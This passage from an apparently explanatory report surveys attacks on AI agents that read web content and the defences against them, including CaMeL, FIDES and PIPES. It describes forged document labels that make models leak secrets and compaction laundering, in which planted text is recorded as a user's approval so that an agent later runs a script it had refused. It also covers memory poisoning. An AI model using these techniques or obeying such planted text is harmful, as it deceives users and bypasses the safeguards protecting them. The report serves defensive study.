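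A general warning might still make a model less likely to accept false claims, but none of the experiments in this section measured that. To test it directly, researchers could plant the false recall in a page, give the page to the same model with and without the warning, and count how often the model's answers presented the recall as fact. They would also need to run the test with a genuine recall, because a warning that made the model less likely to accept any claim would lower the first count without helping it tell false recalls from genuine ones.

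A small calculation shows the problem with putting the same warning on every page. Suppose the agent starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that Tarnwick recalled the T4. The forum thread multiplies the odds of a recall by 40, and a notice from the product-safety regulator would multiply them by 1,000. Suppose also that the warning makes the agent count each source at half its normal weight, which means taking the square root of its multiplier. (All these numbers are invented.)

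| What the agent reads | Belief in a recall, no warning | With the same warning on every page |
|---|---|---|
| Only the forum thread | 68% | 25% |
| Only the regulator's notice | 98% | 62% |

The warning leads the agent to reject the rumour, but it also makes the agent uncertain about a real recall. The agent falls back on the answer it would have given without searching, which may be useless for a little-known heater. To help with false claims, a label would have to differ between pages, for example by stating that anyone can post on this forum. Even that might not change the answer, given how the deep-research systems described earlier treated misleading documents.

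### Forged labels

If models respond to labels about a document's status, an attacker can write such labels too. In June, Zhu (2026) tested this in *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* with planted text that imitated the metadata a retrieval system might attach to a page, such as a line stating that the source is verified or that policy permits exact quotation. The planted text contained no commands, and the model saw it in the same prompt as the real system's labels.

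Each test document contained a fake password or access key. The system prompt told the model not to reveal such values, and the user asked for an exact copy of the line containing the secret. Zhu ran 200 trials per condition on six models and counted an answer as unsafe if it reproduced any part of the secret.

DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked in 20.5% of trials on average with the forged labels, compared with 30.0% with ordinary injected commands. It almost never leaked without either. GPT-5.5 leaked in only 1.2% of trials with forged labels. GLM-4.7 leaked so often without any attack that it is hard to judge the labels' effect from its results.

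Qwen3.5-397B seems to have responded to the meaning of forged labels and not just to the extra formatting. It leaked in 68.0% of trials with no forged label. The rate rose to 91.5% with a label stating that disclosure was allowed and to 83.5% with one claiming to be a trusted reference. It was 69.0% with a meaningless label and 67.0% with one that forbade quotation.

Detectors that look for commands often missed forged labels. When Zhu used DeepSeek as a detector, it flagged 72.9% of the ordinary injections but only 2.0% of the forged labels. Gemini flagged 100% of the ordinary injections and 68.2% of the forged labels.

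Zhu then changed how the prompt presented the document to DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Presentation | Fake secret leaked |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 20.67% |
| General warning | 13.17% |
| Spotlighting-style delimiters | 4.00% |
| StruQ-style separation of instructions and data | 0.00% |
| Explicit rule about labels inside documents | 0.17% |

The explicit rule stated that any labels, policies or claims about origin inside a retrieved document are data and can't change the system's policy. This is still a warning in ordinary language, but it names what the attacker is forging. The general warning stopped fewer than half of the leaks on this model, and on Qwen3.5-397B it raised the average leak rate from 85.4% to 93.5%. Zhu suggests that the warning may have drawn the model's attention to the sensitive text. The StruQ-style prompt copied StruQ's layout but not its training, so its 0.00% is not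 a result for StruQ itself. The experiment did not include attacks adapted to any of these presentations, and the results in *The Attacker Moves Second* are a good reason to expect worse figures against such attacks.

Another test put the same claim of authority in different places in the prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked in 25.0% of trials when the claim came from the document, in 15.0% when it came from the system, and in none when the prompt presented it as a quotation from the document. Gemini 3.1 Pro distinguished between document and system as a designer would hope, leaking in 87.0% of trials when the claim came from the system and in none when it came from the document.

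Gemini was less consistent in other tests. In a test with a standard retrieval framework, forged labels caused no leaks, but in a later run of a similar test they caused leaks in 22.5% and 29.0% of trials. The retrieval method also affected the results. With forged labels, DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked in up to 47% of trials when the system searched by a mix of keywords and embeddings, but in no more than 3% with keyword search over separate paragraphs. Zhu thinks the keyword search often split the forged label from the secret, so the model didn't see them together.

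Zhu measured leaked secrets, so the results don't establish whether a forged label makes a model believe a false claim. They do show that some models treat a document's description of itself as if the system had written it. The heater's detractor could exploit this by adding a line to the forum post saying the regulator has verified the recall. That line is neither an order nor part of the story about the fires, so a warning against obeying the page would not cover it. If the system's own labels for checked sources use similar wording in the same prompt, the agent has little basis for telling the two apart. This is one reason some designers keep such labels in program code rather than in the text.

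## Experiments on whether warnings survive summaries and memory

A warning on the heater thread may work on the first model that reads it but never reach the model that answers the shopper. A grounding model condenses the thread into a few sentences, and an agent that runs for hours or remembers earlier conversations may condense those sentences again. Each of these steps is a hand-off, where one model's output becomes another model's input or stored memory.

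Suppose the first model receives the recall story with a label stating that an anonymous user posted it and nobody has checked it. If the story survives the hand-off, four things can happen to the label:

| Outcome | What the next model might read |
|---|---|
| Kept | An anonymous forum user claims that Tarnwick recalled the T4 in March. Nobody has verified this. |
| Weakened | According to a forum, Tarnwick recalled the T4 in March. |
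| Detached | Tarnwick recalled the T4 in March. The heater switches off if it tips over. Some of this information is unverified. |
| Lost | Tarnwick recalled the T4 in March. |

The weakened version still gives a source but omits the warning that nobody has checked the story. The detached version keeps the warning but doesn't show the next model which sentence it applies to.

### An audit of summaries and memory notes

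*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) gives the most detailed count, which covers claims about permission. In multi-agent systems, one agent often tells another that somebody has authorised an action, such as resetting a password. Hu marked such claims "(UNVERIFIED)" and had small open models summarise them or compress them into memory notes. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then classified 60 summaries and 250 memory notes by whether the unverified status was kept, weakened or lost, or the claim itself was missing. They did not know which model had written each one. Hu gives examples of detached warnings but did not count them separately.

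The summarisers lost the status in six of 60 summaries (10%) by one annotator's count and eight (13%) by the other's. The rate for the memory compressors ranged from 36 to 90% across five models.

| Model | Summaries that lost the status (of 12) | Memory notes that lost it | Memory notes that lost or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 to 7 | 66% | 78% |
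| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 60% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | no test | 44% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 36% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | no test | no test |

Nearly all the losses in summaries came from the smallest model. The other four summarisers lost the status once in 48 attempts. But Llama-3.1-8B, which never lost it in a summary, lost it in 90% of its memory notes, so how well a model keeps the status in summaries doesn't predict how well it will keep it in memory. Memory notes are meant to be short, which probably makes a status tag easy to cut. The two tests also used different scenarios, so length may not fully explain the difference.

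Searching for the exact tag would have overstated the losses. The tag was missing from 60 to 100% of memory notes, depending on the model, but some of those notes expressed the same doubt in other words. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper judge, also overstated the losses, classing 75% of the summaries as having lost the status, including many in which both stronger models found it intact. A developer who uses a small model to check whether warnings survive could get a badly wrong answer.

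Models deciding whether to allow actions generally approved more of the risky ones once the status was gone, and often did so even when its wording remained at the end of the note.

Hu also tested whether a more structured label would survive better. Hu put the same status through one summary as an ordinary sentence, as a field in JSON (a standard format for structured data) or as bracketed tags. The table shows how often the status stayed attached to its claim, with a range where the annotators disagreed.

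| Form of the status | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | 100% | 20 to 25% |
| JSON field | 10% | 85 to 88% |
| Bracketed tags | 23 to 35% | 35 to 42% |

The best format for one model was the worst or nearly the worst for the other. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is also hard to reconcile with the audit, where the same model lost the status in none of its 12 summaries. The format test was stricter because it counted a weakened status as a failure, but few of the audited summaries had weakened it either. Whether the status survives seems to depend heavily on the prompt and the items, so the 10 to 13% figure can't be assumed to hold for summarisers in general.

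These models have at most 14 billion parameters and are far weaker than those in current commercial agents. The tag also differs from a warning prefix on web text because it sits next to a single claim rather than before a whole page. That claim is about permission, so the difference between "authorised" and "reportedly authorised" matters. There is little reason for a summary of what a page says about heaters to repeat a security notice. I suspect a prefix does worse, but Hu's data aren't enough to confirm it.

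### Several hand-offs in a row

Losses add up when a claim passes through several steps. If hand-off i keeps the warning with probability kᵢ, and the losses are independent, the probability that the warning survives all n hand-offs is

k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

If a summariser keeps 88% of warnings and a memory step then keeps 40% of those, about 35% reach the final model (0.88 × 0.40). These rates are close to Hu's figures for summarisers overall and for Qwen2.5-7B's memory notes, and they count weakened warnings as kept. If weakened warnings count as lost, the rates fall to 83% and 16%, and about 13% of warnings reach the final model (0.83 × 0.16).

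Whether the losses are independent matters less than whether the second rate holds. If both rates hold, 28% of warnings survive when the losses overlap as little as possible, and 40% survive when they overlap as much as possible. But the second rate may not hold, because the memory step receives whatever the summariser wrote instead of the original tag.

Hu's two-step chain shows this. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the summariser and Qwen2.5-7B as the memory compressor, wording that expressed the status survived in 59% of the final notes. Replacing only the summariser, with Llama-3.1-8B, raised this to 98%. The same memory step therefore kept far more when the summariser had phrased the doubt well. These percentages count surviving words, including detached ones, so they can't be compared directly with the audit. They suggest that a developer with several hand-offs should measure the whole chain instead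 of multiplying the rates for its parts.

### Caveats in ordinary summaries

Models also drop caveats that web pages themselves contain. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping a quantity or a restriction on who was studied, changing past tense to present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

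In one case, an abstract reported that two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarised the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease. The summary left out the doses, the comparison and the time limit, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

When DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B summarised 100 medical abstracts, the share with a broad conclusion rose by 26 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. For Claude models, the change was between −1 and 20 points. For full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those experts had written of the same articles for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

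Asking for accuracy made most models overgeneralize more. When the prompt told models not to introduce inaccuracies, DeepSeek's increase went from 26 to 67 points, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, helped more. At zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

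The measure is strict enough to count changing "coffee did not increase extra heartbeats" to "coffee does not increase extra heartbeats" as a broader claim, although few readers would be misled by the tense. The latest tests date from March 2025 and used models that newer ones have since replaced. But broadening claims in this way could do real damage in the heater thread, even without a warning label. If the post had reported a rumour that Tarnwick might be recalling some T4s, a summary saying "Tarnwick recalled the T4" would have removed the only sign of doubt, and the attacker wouldn't have had to write an outright lie.

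Newer models still lose information when they condense text. Agents on long tasks use compaction, in which a model replaces the agent's history with a summary that fits in the context. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took tasks that agents had completed, compacted the history partway through and had twelve frontier models continue from the summary. They completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and the best of them, Claude Opus 5, completed 68.5%. The benchmark measures task completion, not whether warnings survive compaction.

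Safety rules can also disappear when an agent compacts its history. *Governance Decay* (2026) studies this loss and describes an attack that biases the summariser towards deleting a legitimate rule. An attacker could presumably get a warning label deleted in the same way.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested five compaction methods with four frontier models on long tasks, and none consistently beat an ordinary summary. One method saved the full history in a file so that the agent could look up whatever the summary omitted. Such a file might still help with warnings, but the agent would have no reason to open it unless it suspected a warning was missing.

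### Memory that drops the source

Long-term memory makes the problem last longer. If the shopper's agent stores "The T4 was recalled in March" today, it may use the note six months later to answer a question about a different heater, after the forum has deleted the thread.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, blame the usual format. Most systems store past interactions as plain text, and the agent later confuses what it read with what it established. Their alternative, which stores evidence, search cues and supported claims separately, beat existing memory systems on two benchmarks, especially where a question depended on tracking sources. (The next section deals with records of this kind.)

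A claim can also gain authority in memory, which is a separate harm from wrong answers to questions about sources. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether memory preserves differences in source authority. It keeps the claim and the later task the same and changes only the authority of the claim's source. The claim can be true and contain no instructions, so the same design could show whether an agent treats the forum user's claim and the regulator's claim alike once both are in memory.

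Removing such a claim afterwards may be difficult. Deleting the note about the recall would not delete a shopping guide that the agent had written from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers on agents that update their own memory, tools or workflows. It found plenty of work on keeping bad material out, but little on repairing what an agent has since derived from it.

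Attackers can also make agents more likely to retrieve a stored note. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) simulates a town of agents whose memory system ranks notes partly by an importance score that a model assigns. GPT-4o gave the planted text an average score of 1.94 out of 10. When the text included a request for a high rating, the average was 10. Without that request, the planted text soon died out because the agents retrieved other memories instead.

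### Planted text credited to the user

A hand-off can attach the wrong label as well as lose the right one. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested whether coding agents that compact their history come to remember an attacker's words as the user's. Dabirsiaghi works at Pixee, a security company.

A coding agent normally stores each message's role, such as user or tool, in a separate field. Before summarising a conversation, some agents flatten it into one long text, with a short label at the start of each message to show who is speaking. They don't escape those labels when the same characters appear inside a web page or a file, so an attacker can write a page containing the user's label followed by an approval the user never gave. Because the approval looks like a user instruction, which the summariser is supposed to preserve, the summariser copies it into the summary. The agent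 then discards the original history, which would have shown that the approval came from the page.

Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in nine agents, with 15 trials for each, spread over three frontier models:

| How the agent passes its history to the summariser | Agent | Recorded the planted line as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened into labelled text | pi, opencode, Aider | 100% each |
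| Flattened into labelled text | OpenHands | 93% |
| Flattened into labelled text | Cline | 87% |
| Roles kept in separate fields | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0% each |

The forged label causes most of the misattribution. In a separate test on pi, the summary credited the planted words to the user in 87% of trials with the label and 6% without it. In agents that kept the roles separate, the words often still reached the summary, but the summary credited them to a document. This is one of the more encouraging results on attribution, because it shows that current models can preserve a source through a summary when the program clearly identifies it.

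The result is less reassuring for the heater. A detractor who wants people to believe in a recall doesn't need to speak as the shopper. The test counted a summary as a success only if the summary credited the line to the user, so a summary that stated the recall as fact with no source would not have counted.

Dabirsiaghi compacted 54 agent histories five times each, and in every one, the planted false claim appeared either in all five summaries or in none. The multiplication in the earlier example would have predicted a steady decline with each compaction. Instead, the first summary largely determined whether the claim appeared in later ones, so a developer who protects the first summary may also protect the rest.

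### Prompt rules and code checks

Gemini CLI's summarising prompt includes a rule against following instructions found in the history. The agent also keeps roles separate, so Dabirsiaghi tested the rule on flattened text to isolate the rule's effect.

| Summarising model from | Laundered without the rule | Laundered with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 53% | 46% |
| OpenAI | 83% | 62% |
| Zhipu | 86% | 60% |

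*Compaction Laundering* says in its discussion that the rule never brings the rate below 60%, but the rate for Anthropic's model was 46%. The broader point holds, since all three rates remain high. A rule against obeying instructions doesn't address the error, which is attributing a statement to the wrong source. A second rule, which targets attribution, did somewhat better than the first on Anthropic's model (42%) but worse on the other two.

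The other defence is ordinary code that runs after the summary is finished. It checks each statement that the summary credits to the user against the user's real messages, which the program still has. If the statement is more similar to untrusted text than to anything the user wrote, the program relabels it as unattributed. At the recommended setting, this caught 77% of the laundered lines and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate statements. Requiring an exact match with a user message caught nearly all the laundered lines, but wrongly relabelled at least 72% of legitimate statements, because good summaries paraphrase the user's words.

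The 2% comes from only four clean sessions, and nobody has attacked the check with text written to beat it. Dabirsiaghi expects an attacker who imitated the user's phrasing would often get past it. A simpler fix is to neutralise role labels inside web pages and files before flattening the history, which should lower the rate to about that of the unlabelled text.

The check works because the program has an independent record of what the user wrote. It would not protect a warning on the forum thread unless the program also recorded which claims came from the forum.

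### From staged tests to a live agent

In the main tests, Dabirsiaghi fed prepared histories to each agent's real summarising code. This measures the summary well but gives less evidence about what the agent does next. When a new agent received pi's summary and could run commands, it ran the attacker's command in five of five trials with short histories. With histories of about 112,000 tokens or more, it did so in two of five, although the planted approval reached the summary every time. A genuine approval from the user produced the same rates, so the drop doesn't show that the agent had detected the forgery.

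The live test used the real pi program and a scripted user. The agent fetched a setup guide from the attacker's site, inspected the script the guide recommended and refused to run it. The user then triggered compaction and sent another ordinary message, after which the agent ran the script in three of six sessions. In five control sessions, which used the same guide without the forged line, the agent never ran the script after compaction.

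The rate was about half the rate in the short staged tests, though both figures come from very few trials. One reason was that the agent's refusal sometimes survived in the summary and counteracted the false approval. Another was the user's next message, since the agent sometimes ran the script after a question about what came next but never after a bare "ok".

In one successful attack, the summary kept nearly all of the agent's concerns, including that the script came over an insecure connection, downloaded a program and registered the computer with an outside service. But it also said that the user had approved running the script. A check for surviving warning words would have passed this summary, even though its conclusion was the opposite of the agent's.

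The model can also protect the user from the false approval by refusing to compact the poisoned history into a summary. Claude Opus 5 refused in 10 of 18 attempts, while the GPT and GLM models never did. However, an agent that can't compact its history can't continue a long task.

### Name tags on messages between agents

If labels tend to disappear when models rewrite text, program code can add a new label at each hand-off. Lee and Tiwari tried this on teams of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents that passed messages along a chain. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page containing an instruction that copied itself into each agent's output. Their defence, LLM tagging, put the sending agent's name before every message so that the next agent wouldn't mistake it for a request from the user.

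| Defence | Attack success rate alone | With name tags |
|---|---|---|
| Marking, with a symbol inserted between words | 76% | 0% |
| Rule never to change the user's instructions | no figure | 3% |
| Repeating the user's instructions around the message | nearly 100% | 16% |

Name tags alone lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. The combinations look far better, but the first row is a reason for caution, because marking stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari wrote a version that got around the symbol and succeeded 76% of the time. They wrote all their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones may get past the tags. Both models are also old now.

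Code adds the tag after the model has finished writing, so no summariser can drop it. But the tag names only the last agent to handle the text. When the grounding model passes on the recall story, the tag correctly names the grounding model as the sender, but the main agent doesn't learn that the story came from the forum. If the grounding model is normally reliable, its name might even make the story more believable. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) argues that the system's architecture, not its prompts, should limit what one agent's message can make another do.

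### Warnings on web pages

A brief search in October 2026 found no experiment that tests whether a warning placed on web text still reaches the next model after one model writes an answer from that text, though one may exist. The closest design is in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), where a main agent summarises several documents with the help of a sub-agent. A judge model checks whether the final summary discloses that the sub-agent's report on a document is unreliable. The judge's instructions distinguish this disclosure from a bare "according to the sub-agent", just as one would distinguish a kept warning from a weakened one.

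Another of Dabirsiaghi's staged tests addresses the question indirectly. Each history contained the agent's own careful refusal to run a script that a web page had recommended, with specific objections to the script. The page carried various forgeries meant to overcome the refusal. By the paper's counts, the agent's objections survived in 44 of 50 summaries, and the agent ran the script once. The test used two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, so a current model's summary can preserve a warning about web content when the warning is detailed and gives reasons.

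The exceptions occurred mostly when the page combined a forged approval with fabricated evidence that the script was safe. In that condition, Luna's summaries kept the objections in only one of five trials. Dabirsiaghi calls the agent's objections "forge-resistant", which fits Terra better than Luna. The counts are rough because they relied on keywords.

A stock notice that a program places before every page gives no specific reasons, and it may be much easier to drop than a warning that does. To test this, an experimenter could give a grounding model two versions of the heater thread, one with a general notice and one with a sentence explaining that anyone can post on the forum and that the regulator's list shows no recall. The experimenter would then count how often each warning was kept, weakened, detached or lost.

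## Systems that record origin outside the text

A summariser can drop the words "posted by an anonymous user" from the text it is rewriting, but not from a separate record that it never handles. Suppose the program that runs the shopper's agent keeps an entry for the heater thread, recording that it came from a public forum, that anyone with an account could have written it and that nobody has checked it. When a model summarises the thread, the program copies those details into a new entry for the summary, and the model's wording can't change them. Coding agents that kept message roles in separate fields avoided forged user approvals in much the same way.

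The entry holds provenance (where the content came from and what has happened to it since) and verification status (whether anyone has checked the claim). The program can fill in the provenance itself because it fetched the page, but the status can change only after someone checks the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a record of what influenced an agent from a record of what supports its conclusion. A false note in memory, for example, can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. The paper reviews 71 works on such records, and no benchmark in its catalogue tests the complete chain of provenance.

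The systems with the strongest guarantees come from information-flow control, a branch of computer security. Code labels the data, keeps the labels attached as the data moves, and checks them before the data can influence anything important.

### Planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. Suppose the shopper asks an agent to find out whether Tarnwick has recalled the T4 and email the answer to her sister. By the account in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that extends CaMeL, the request would go through these steps:

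1. The planning model reads the shopper's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. The program searches the web, has the reading model extract a finding, looks up the sister's address in the shopper's contacts and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs this program and calls the search tool.
3. The reading model receives the forum thread and returns a finding. It has no way to send instructions back to the planning model.
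4. The interpreter stores the finding as a variable, with tags that record its sources and who may read it.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy receives the proposed call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

The thread can't add a step to the plan, because the plan existed before any model read the thread. An attacker could still change the data the plan uses. If the agent had taken the sister's address from a web page, for example, an attacker could have planted a different address there and diverted a legitimate email. CaMeL extends Willison's pattern with tags that let a policy refuse an address from such a source.

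All of this assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, that the tags are right and that somebody has written a policy for the relevant harm. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises the choice of Python. Python determines data types only while the program runs, errors can redirect it, and code can examine itself, all of which make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. Another practical drawback is that a planner that fixes its plan before reading the data can't handle unexpected content unless the plan already has a branch for it.

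In this example, CaMeL would send the email to the right person, and the email could still report the false recall.

### Labels that spread

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built FIDES at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES also uses the Dual LLM pattern, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out. Its planner works step by step, so it doesn't have to write the whole plan in advance. The program tracks two labels on everything it reads. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data.

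A language model mixes its inputs in ways that no program can trace exactly, so FIDES gives a model's output the most restrictive combination of its inputs' labels. For a summary of the regulator's list and the forum thread,

label(summary) = label(list) ⊔ label(thread)

where ⊔, called the join, gives the lowest label that covers both inputs. Trusted ⊔ untrusted is untrusted. A sentence in the thread could have changed how the model described the list, or made it leave the list out, so labelling the summary as trusted would be unsafe even if every word in it happened to come from the regulator.

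This caution can block an action the user asked for. Suppose the shopper tells the agent to request a refund if the regulator has listed a recall, and a developer has marked the regulator's site as trusted. The agent is allowed to send the request if it reads only the list, but not if it reads the thread first, even though the list is the same.

Without that special marking, the two-value label would not distinguish the pages at all. Costa and colleagues treat everything from a public web search as untrusted, which puts the regulator and the anonymous poster in the same class, just as one warning on every page does. Their paper also describes a richer label that lists everyone who could have written the data. The join then becomes the union of the lists:

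| Item | Who could have written it |
|---|---|
| Regulator's list | The regulator |
| Forum thread | Anyone with a forum account |
| Summary of both | The regulator, or anyone with a forum account |

This keeps the regulator's name but still can't connect it to a particular sentence in the summary.

FIDES hides less trusted data from the planner to keep the planner's context trusted. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the planner has read so far, the program stores it as a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, or send the reading model a question about the contents and get the answer back as another variable. Its context stays trusted unless it opens a variable, after which everything it does carries the untrusted label.

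Before each tool call, code checks the labels against a policy. One policy permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only when the call and its arguments are trusted. Another permits the agent to send data through a channel only if everyone on that channel may read the data. Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the effect of a particular sequence of tool calls on stored data. For any two sets of data d₁ and d₂ that have the same public entries,

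g(d₁) and g(d₂) also have the same public entries

so the agent never copies a secret directly into public view. The choice of tool calls can still reveal something. If an agent books a cardiologist only when a private email mentions heart trouble, anyone who sees the booking learns about the email. Preventing that as well would, in their view, restrict agents too much to be practical. The proof also treats the model as deterministic and trusts the user's messages, the model itself and the descriptions of the tools.

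### What FIDES stops and what it costs

The main test used AgentDojo, with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks across office work, travel, banking and workplace chat on Slack. The basic planner in the table reads everything directly. Task completion is the average over the four settings without attacks, and the attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged not to be real injections.

| Planner | Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
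|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | GPT-4o | off | 84% | 152 |
| Basic | GPT-4o | on | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | off | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | on | 50% | 0 |
| Basic | o1 | off | 84% | no figure |
| Basic | o1 | on | 44% | no figure |
| FIDES | o1 | off | 78% | no figure |
| FIDES | o1 | on | 61% | no figure |

The policy checks stopped every attack on both planners, and hiding data in variables let the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. With the checks on, FIDES completes 61% of tasks, against 84% for an unprotected agent. The paper also lists among its main findings that FIDES completes only 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner, but that figure comes from o1 with the checks off, when there is no guarantee.

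Some tasks failed because the models handled variables clumsily. o1 did better than GPT-4o, so current models may do better still. Other tasks fail by design, however capable the model is. For example, many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and a system that forbids untrusted text from directing payments has to refuse them.

The result of zero successful attacks relied on advance knowledge of the attacks, which a developer would not have for the web. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. For most tools, including the one that sends money, the policy they tested also ignored the labels on the arguments and checked only what had influenced the choice to make the call. An altered account number on an invoice could therefore end up in a payment that the user had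 requested. FIDES can enforce a stricter policy on arguments, but this blocks more tasks.

Trusted data can also lead to a poor decision. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden as untrusted, so the model judged a large payment suspicious from its amount alone and changed the password, which no label rule forbade.

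Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft acknowledges in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that this release treats a data source as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. If a developer added a web search without a label, the system would trust text from the heater's detractor as much as the developer's own database. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

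### A wrong answer without a wrong action

When the shopper only asks whether the T4 is safe to leave on overnight, the agent has no email to send and no refund to request. FIDES might handle the question like this. The program stores the forum thread returned by the search as an untrusted variable, and the planner calls the reading model to summarise it. The reading model writes "Tarnwick recalled the T4 in March after two bedroom fires", which the program stores as another untrusted variable. The planner then writes a reply containing that variable's name, and the program replaces the name with the stored text when it displays the reply to the shopper.

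Every label in this sequence is correct, and no policy blocks anything. Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as inconsequential, so the checks apply only to tool calls, a limit they acknowledge. One AgentDojo attack makes the assistant recommend a particular place in glowing terms, and they don't count it as a successful injection because it changes neither the agent's actions nor who sees private data. An attack of that kind would be enough for someone trying to discredit the heater. Costa and colleagues also note that an email could tell the reading model to return an empty summary. A forum post might likewise get the model to leave out the reply that calls the recall a lie.

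Microsoft advises developers that ordinary tool-calling is enough when "the worst case is a wrong answer, not a wrong action". That is reasonable advice about when to use FIDES, since checks on actions do little for an agent that takes no actions. In the shopper's case, though, all of the harm comes from the wrong answer.

The label still records that the sentence on the screen came from an untrusted source, so the developer can have the program mark the sentence or withhold it. Such a mark survives any number of summaries, while a warning written in the text may be lost. Withholding all untrusted text would leave an agent that searches the web with almost nothing to report, and Costa and colleagues expect a significant loss of usefulness.

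### Checking what a source is entitled to claim

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) addresses false claims more directly, by screening each tool response before the agent reads it. In the paper's example, a shopper wants food from the highest-rated restaurant. One restaurant has a rating of 3.9, but its owner can edit its descriptive tags and writes there that the platform has updated the rating to 4.9. The text contains no instructions to the agent. An agent that relies on this claim buys from the wrong restaurant, and a guard that reviews the purchase misses the error because the purchase appears to match the shopper's request.

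PIPES checks that each piece of a response contains the kind of information that belongs there and that it doesn't contradict or override anything from a more trusted source. A restaurant's tags should describe its food, so a platform rating in the tags fails both checks, even if the rating is true.

In PIPES, a developer specifies in advance who controls each field of structured data and what it should contain. Code checks numbers and other fixed formats, and a language model assesses the free text. Emails and web pages can be about anything, so for those the model also reads the agent's recent history to work out what the agent was looking for. If the agent opened the inbox for a verification code from GitHub, a message from another sender that claims to supply the code looks out of place. Code establishes the sender where it can, but a language model makes the judgement, so PIPES doesn't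 offer the kind of guarantee that FIDES does.

The test used 195 attacks across tasks such as restaurant delivery, shopping and travel. An automated attacker had ten attempts at each attack and could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. The figures are averages over six groups of tasks. PromptArmor removes injected prompts from responses, and DRIFT also checks actions against a plan.

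| Defence | Attack success, Gemma 4 31B | Task score, Gemma 4 31B | Attack success, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 90.6% | 21.6% |
| Review of each action | 21.0% | 82.5% | 14.8% |
| PromptArmor | 33.7% | 91.2% | 10.7% |
| DRIFT | 11.4% | 83.1% | 7.1% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1.1% |

These are good results against attacks that contain no commands, with no visible drop in completed tasks. Three of the six groups had only 20 tasks each, so one task changes such a group's score by five points, and the small rise in the task score probably means little. Gemma, a fairly small open model, was both the attacker and the defence. Ten attempts by such an attacker is a much weaker test than the 800 queries Nasr and colleagues allowed.

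Kariyappa and colleagues state that PIPES does not assess whether a claim is true. A false value can pass if it is the expected kind of information, comes from the expected source and contradicts nothing more trusted. The heater post fits this description well, because the agent searched for a recall and people discuss recalls on forums. If the agent has already read a regulator's notice stating that the T4 is not under recall, PIPES has grounds to reject the post. A recall list that doesn't mention the T4 provides much weaker grounds.

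A screen like PIPES should do better against a detractor who adds that the regulator has verified the recall, though the PIPES tests didn't include that case. A forum user has no authority to speak for the regulator, so this claim resembles the restaurant's claim about its rating. Zhu's experiment with forged labels suggests that such a line could influence some models.

In the tests, PIPES responded to a violation by removing the whole offending item, which for a web page could mean an entire post. It might also remove a genuine early report of a fire because the report contradicts an official statement. PIPES also lets a developer attach a warning or ask a person, but the tests covered only removal.

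### Passing a claim with its status

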